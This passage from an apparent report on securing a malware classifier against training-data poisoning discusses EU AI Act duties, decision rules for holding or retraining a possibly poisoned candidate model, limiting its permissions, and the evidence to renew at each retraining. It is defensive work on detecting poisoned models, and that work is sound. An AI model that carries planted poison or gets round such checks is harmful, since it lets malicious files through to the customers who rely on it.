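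Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest duties, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or pretrained components. The article names data poisoning but doesn't specify a test or a tolerable risk, so a provider would still have to write a claim like the vendor's. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs.

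Under Article 43, a change to such a system doesn't need a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the first one, much as with the FDA's change control plans. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The vendor's classifier probably isn't high-risk, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

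### Decisions when the evidence is inconclusive

The vendor should write its decision rules before it sees the results. It should reject any candidate that fails the target test for a listed family and fails again on fresh files. Most other warnings will be less clear, and for those the vendor has three options.

**Hold the candidate.** This makes sense when a further test could settle the matter within days. Holding has a cost, because the incumbent knows less about current malware. Let p be the probability that the candidate is poisoned, H the harm if the vendor promotes it and it is, and C the cost of waiting. The vendor should hold if:

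p × H > C

Suppose a poisoned candidate would let 5,000 malicious files through before it was withdrawn, and keeping the incumbent for another week would let through an extra 100. Holding the candidate is then justified if the probability that it is poisoned is above 2%. If that probability starts at 1%, the candidate should go ahead if no scan is run. A clean scan doesn't change that decision, but an alarm that raises the probability to 4% justifies holding. Counting files is a simplification, since an attack on a hospital may do far more damage than the number of files suggests.

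Waiting doesn't remove poison from the data. If the vendor trains on 12 weeks of files, next week's candidate will learn from most of the same files. Each hold therefore needs a deadline and a specific test for the vendor to run by then.

**Retraining without the doubtful source** is the best option when the warning points to one feed or a group of accounts. Because of churn, the vendor should train several models with the feed and several without it. Suppose five models trained with the feed all pass a suspicious file and five trained without it all block it. If the feed made no difference, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 252. The split would not prove malice, because an honest feed can contain mistakes, but the vendor would have good reason to leave the feed out in either case. The model would then lose whatever it could have learned from the feed about new malware.

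The vendor can promote the candidate with fewer permissions, letting it flag new files but not clear files that the incumbent flags. This blocks the attacker only if the incumbent already detects their malware. With 2% churn, the incumbent would override the candidate on about 10,000 files a day if half of the disagreements are files that only the incumbent flags. If the candidate is right about half of those, customers would have about 5,000 harmless files blocked every day, so the vendor could keep this up only briefly. Operators have more ways to restrict an AI agent. They could let it read files and draft commands but require a person to approve anything that runs a program or sends data out.

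Someone has to be responsible for the remaining doubt. The vendor should record who accepted it, why, and when the acceptance expires. Otherwise an exception made in a hurry could become normal practice.

### Evidence to renew at every retraining

Evidence about the candidate expires when the vendor trains another one, but evidence about the process stays valid until something relevant changes.

| Evidence | At every retraining | Less often |
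| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Count files by feed and account over the whole training set | Review the limits when adding a feed |
| Certificates | Recalculate the votes and tolerances | Review the voting method when the training recipe changes |
| Target tests | Run them on the new candidate | Update the list after each incident, and recheck its coverage twice a year |
| Search | Scan the new candidate | Repeat the planted-poison trial twice a year, and whenever the recipe or scanner changes |
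| Harm limits | Confirm that the rollback version is available and old enough | Repeat the rollback drill every three months |
| The claim | Check that every assumption still holds | Rewrite it when attackers gain new access or a new motive |

The vendor should also rerun the trial after a change that seems harmless, such as lowering the learning rate, which set off Khilar's alarm on clean models.

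Some of this evidence has to come from the training run. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, observe that organisations often make claims about a model only after inspecting the finished product, and suggest collecting evidence during training as well. The vendor therefore needs to save the exact list of files, the code version, the settings and the random seeds each week. Without that record, the vendor could not repeat the run with one feed left out.
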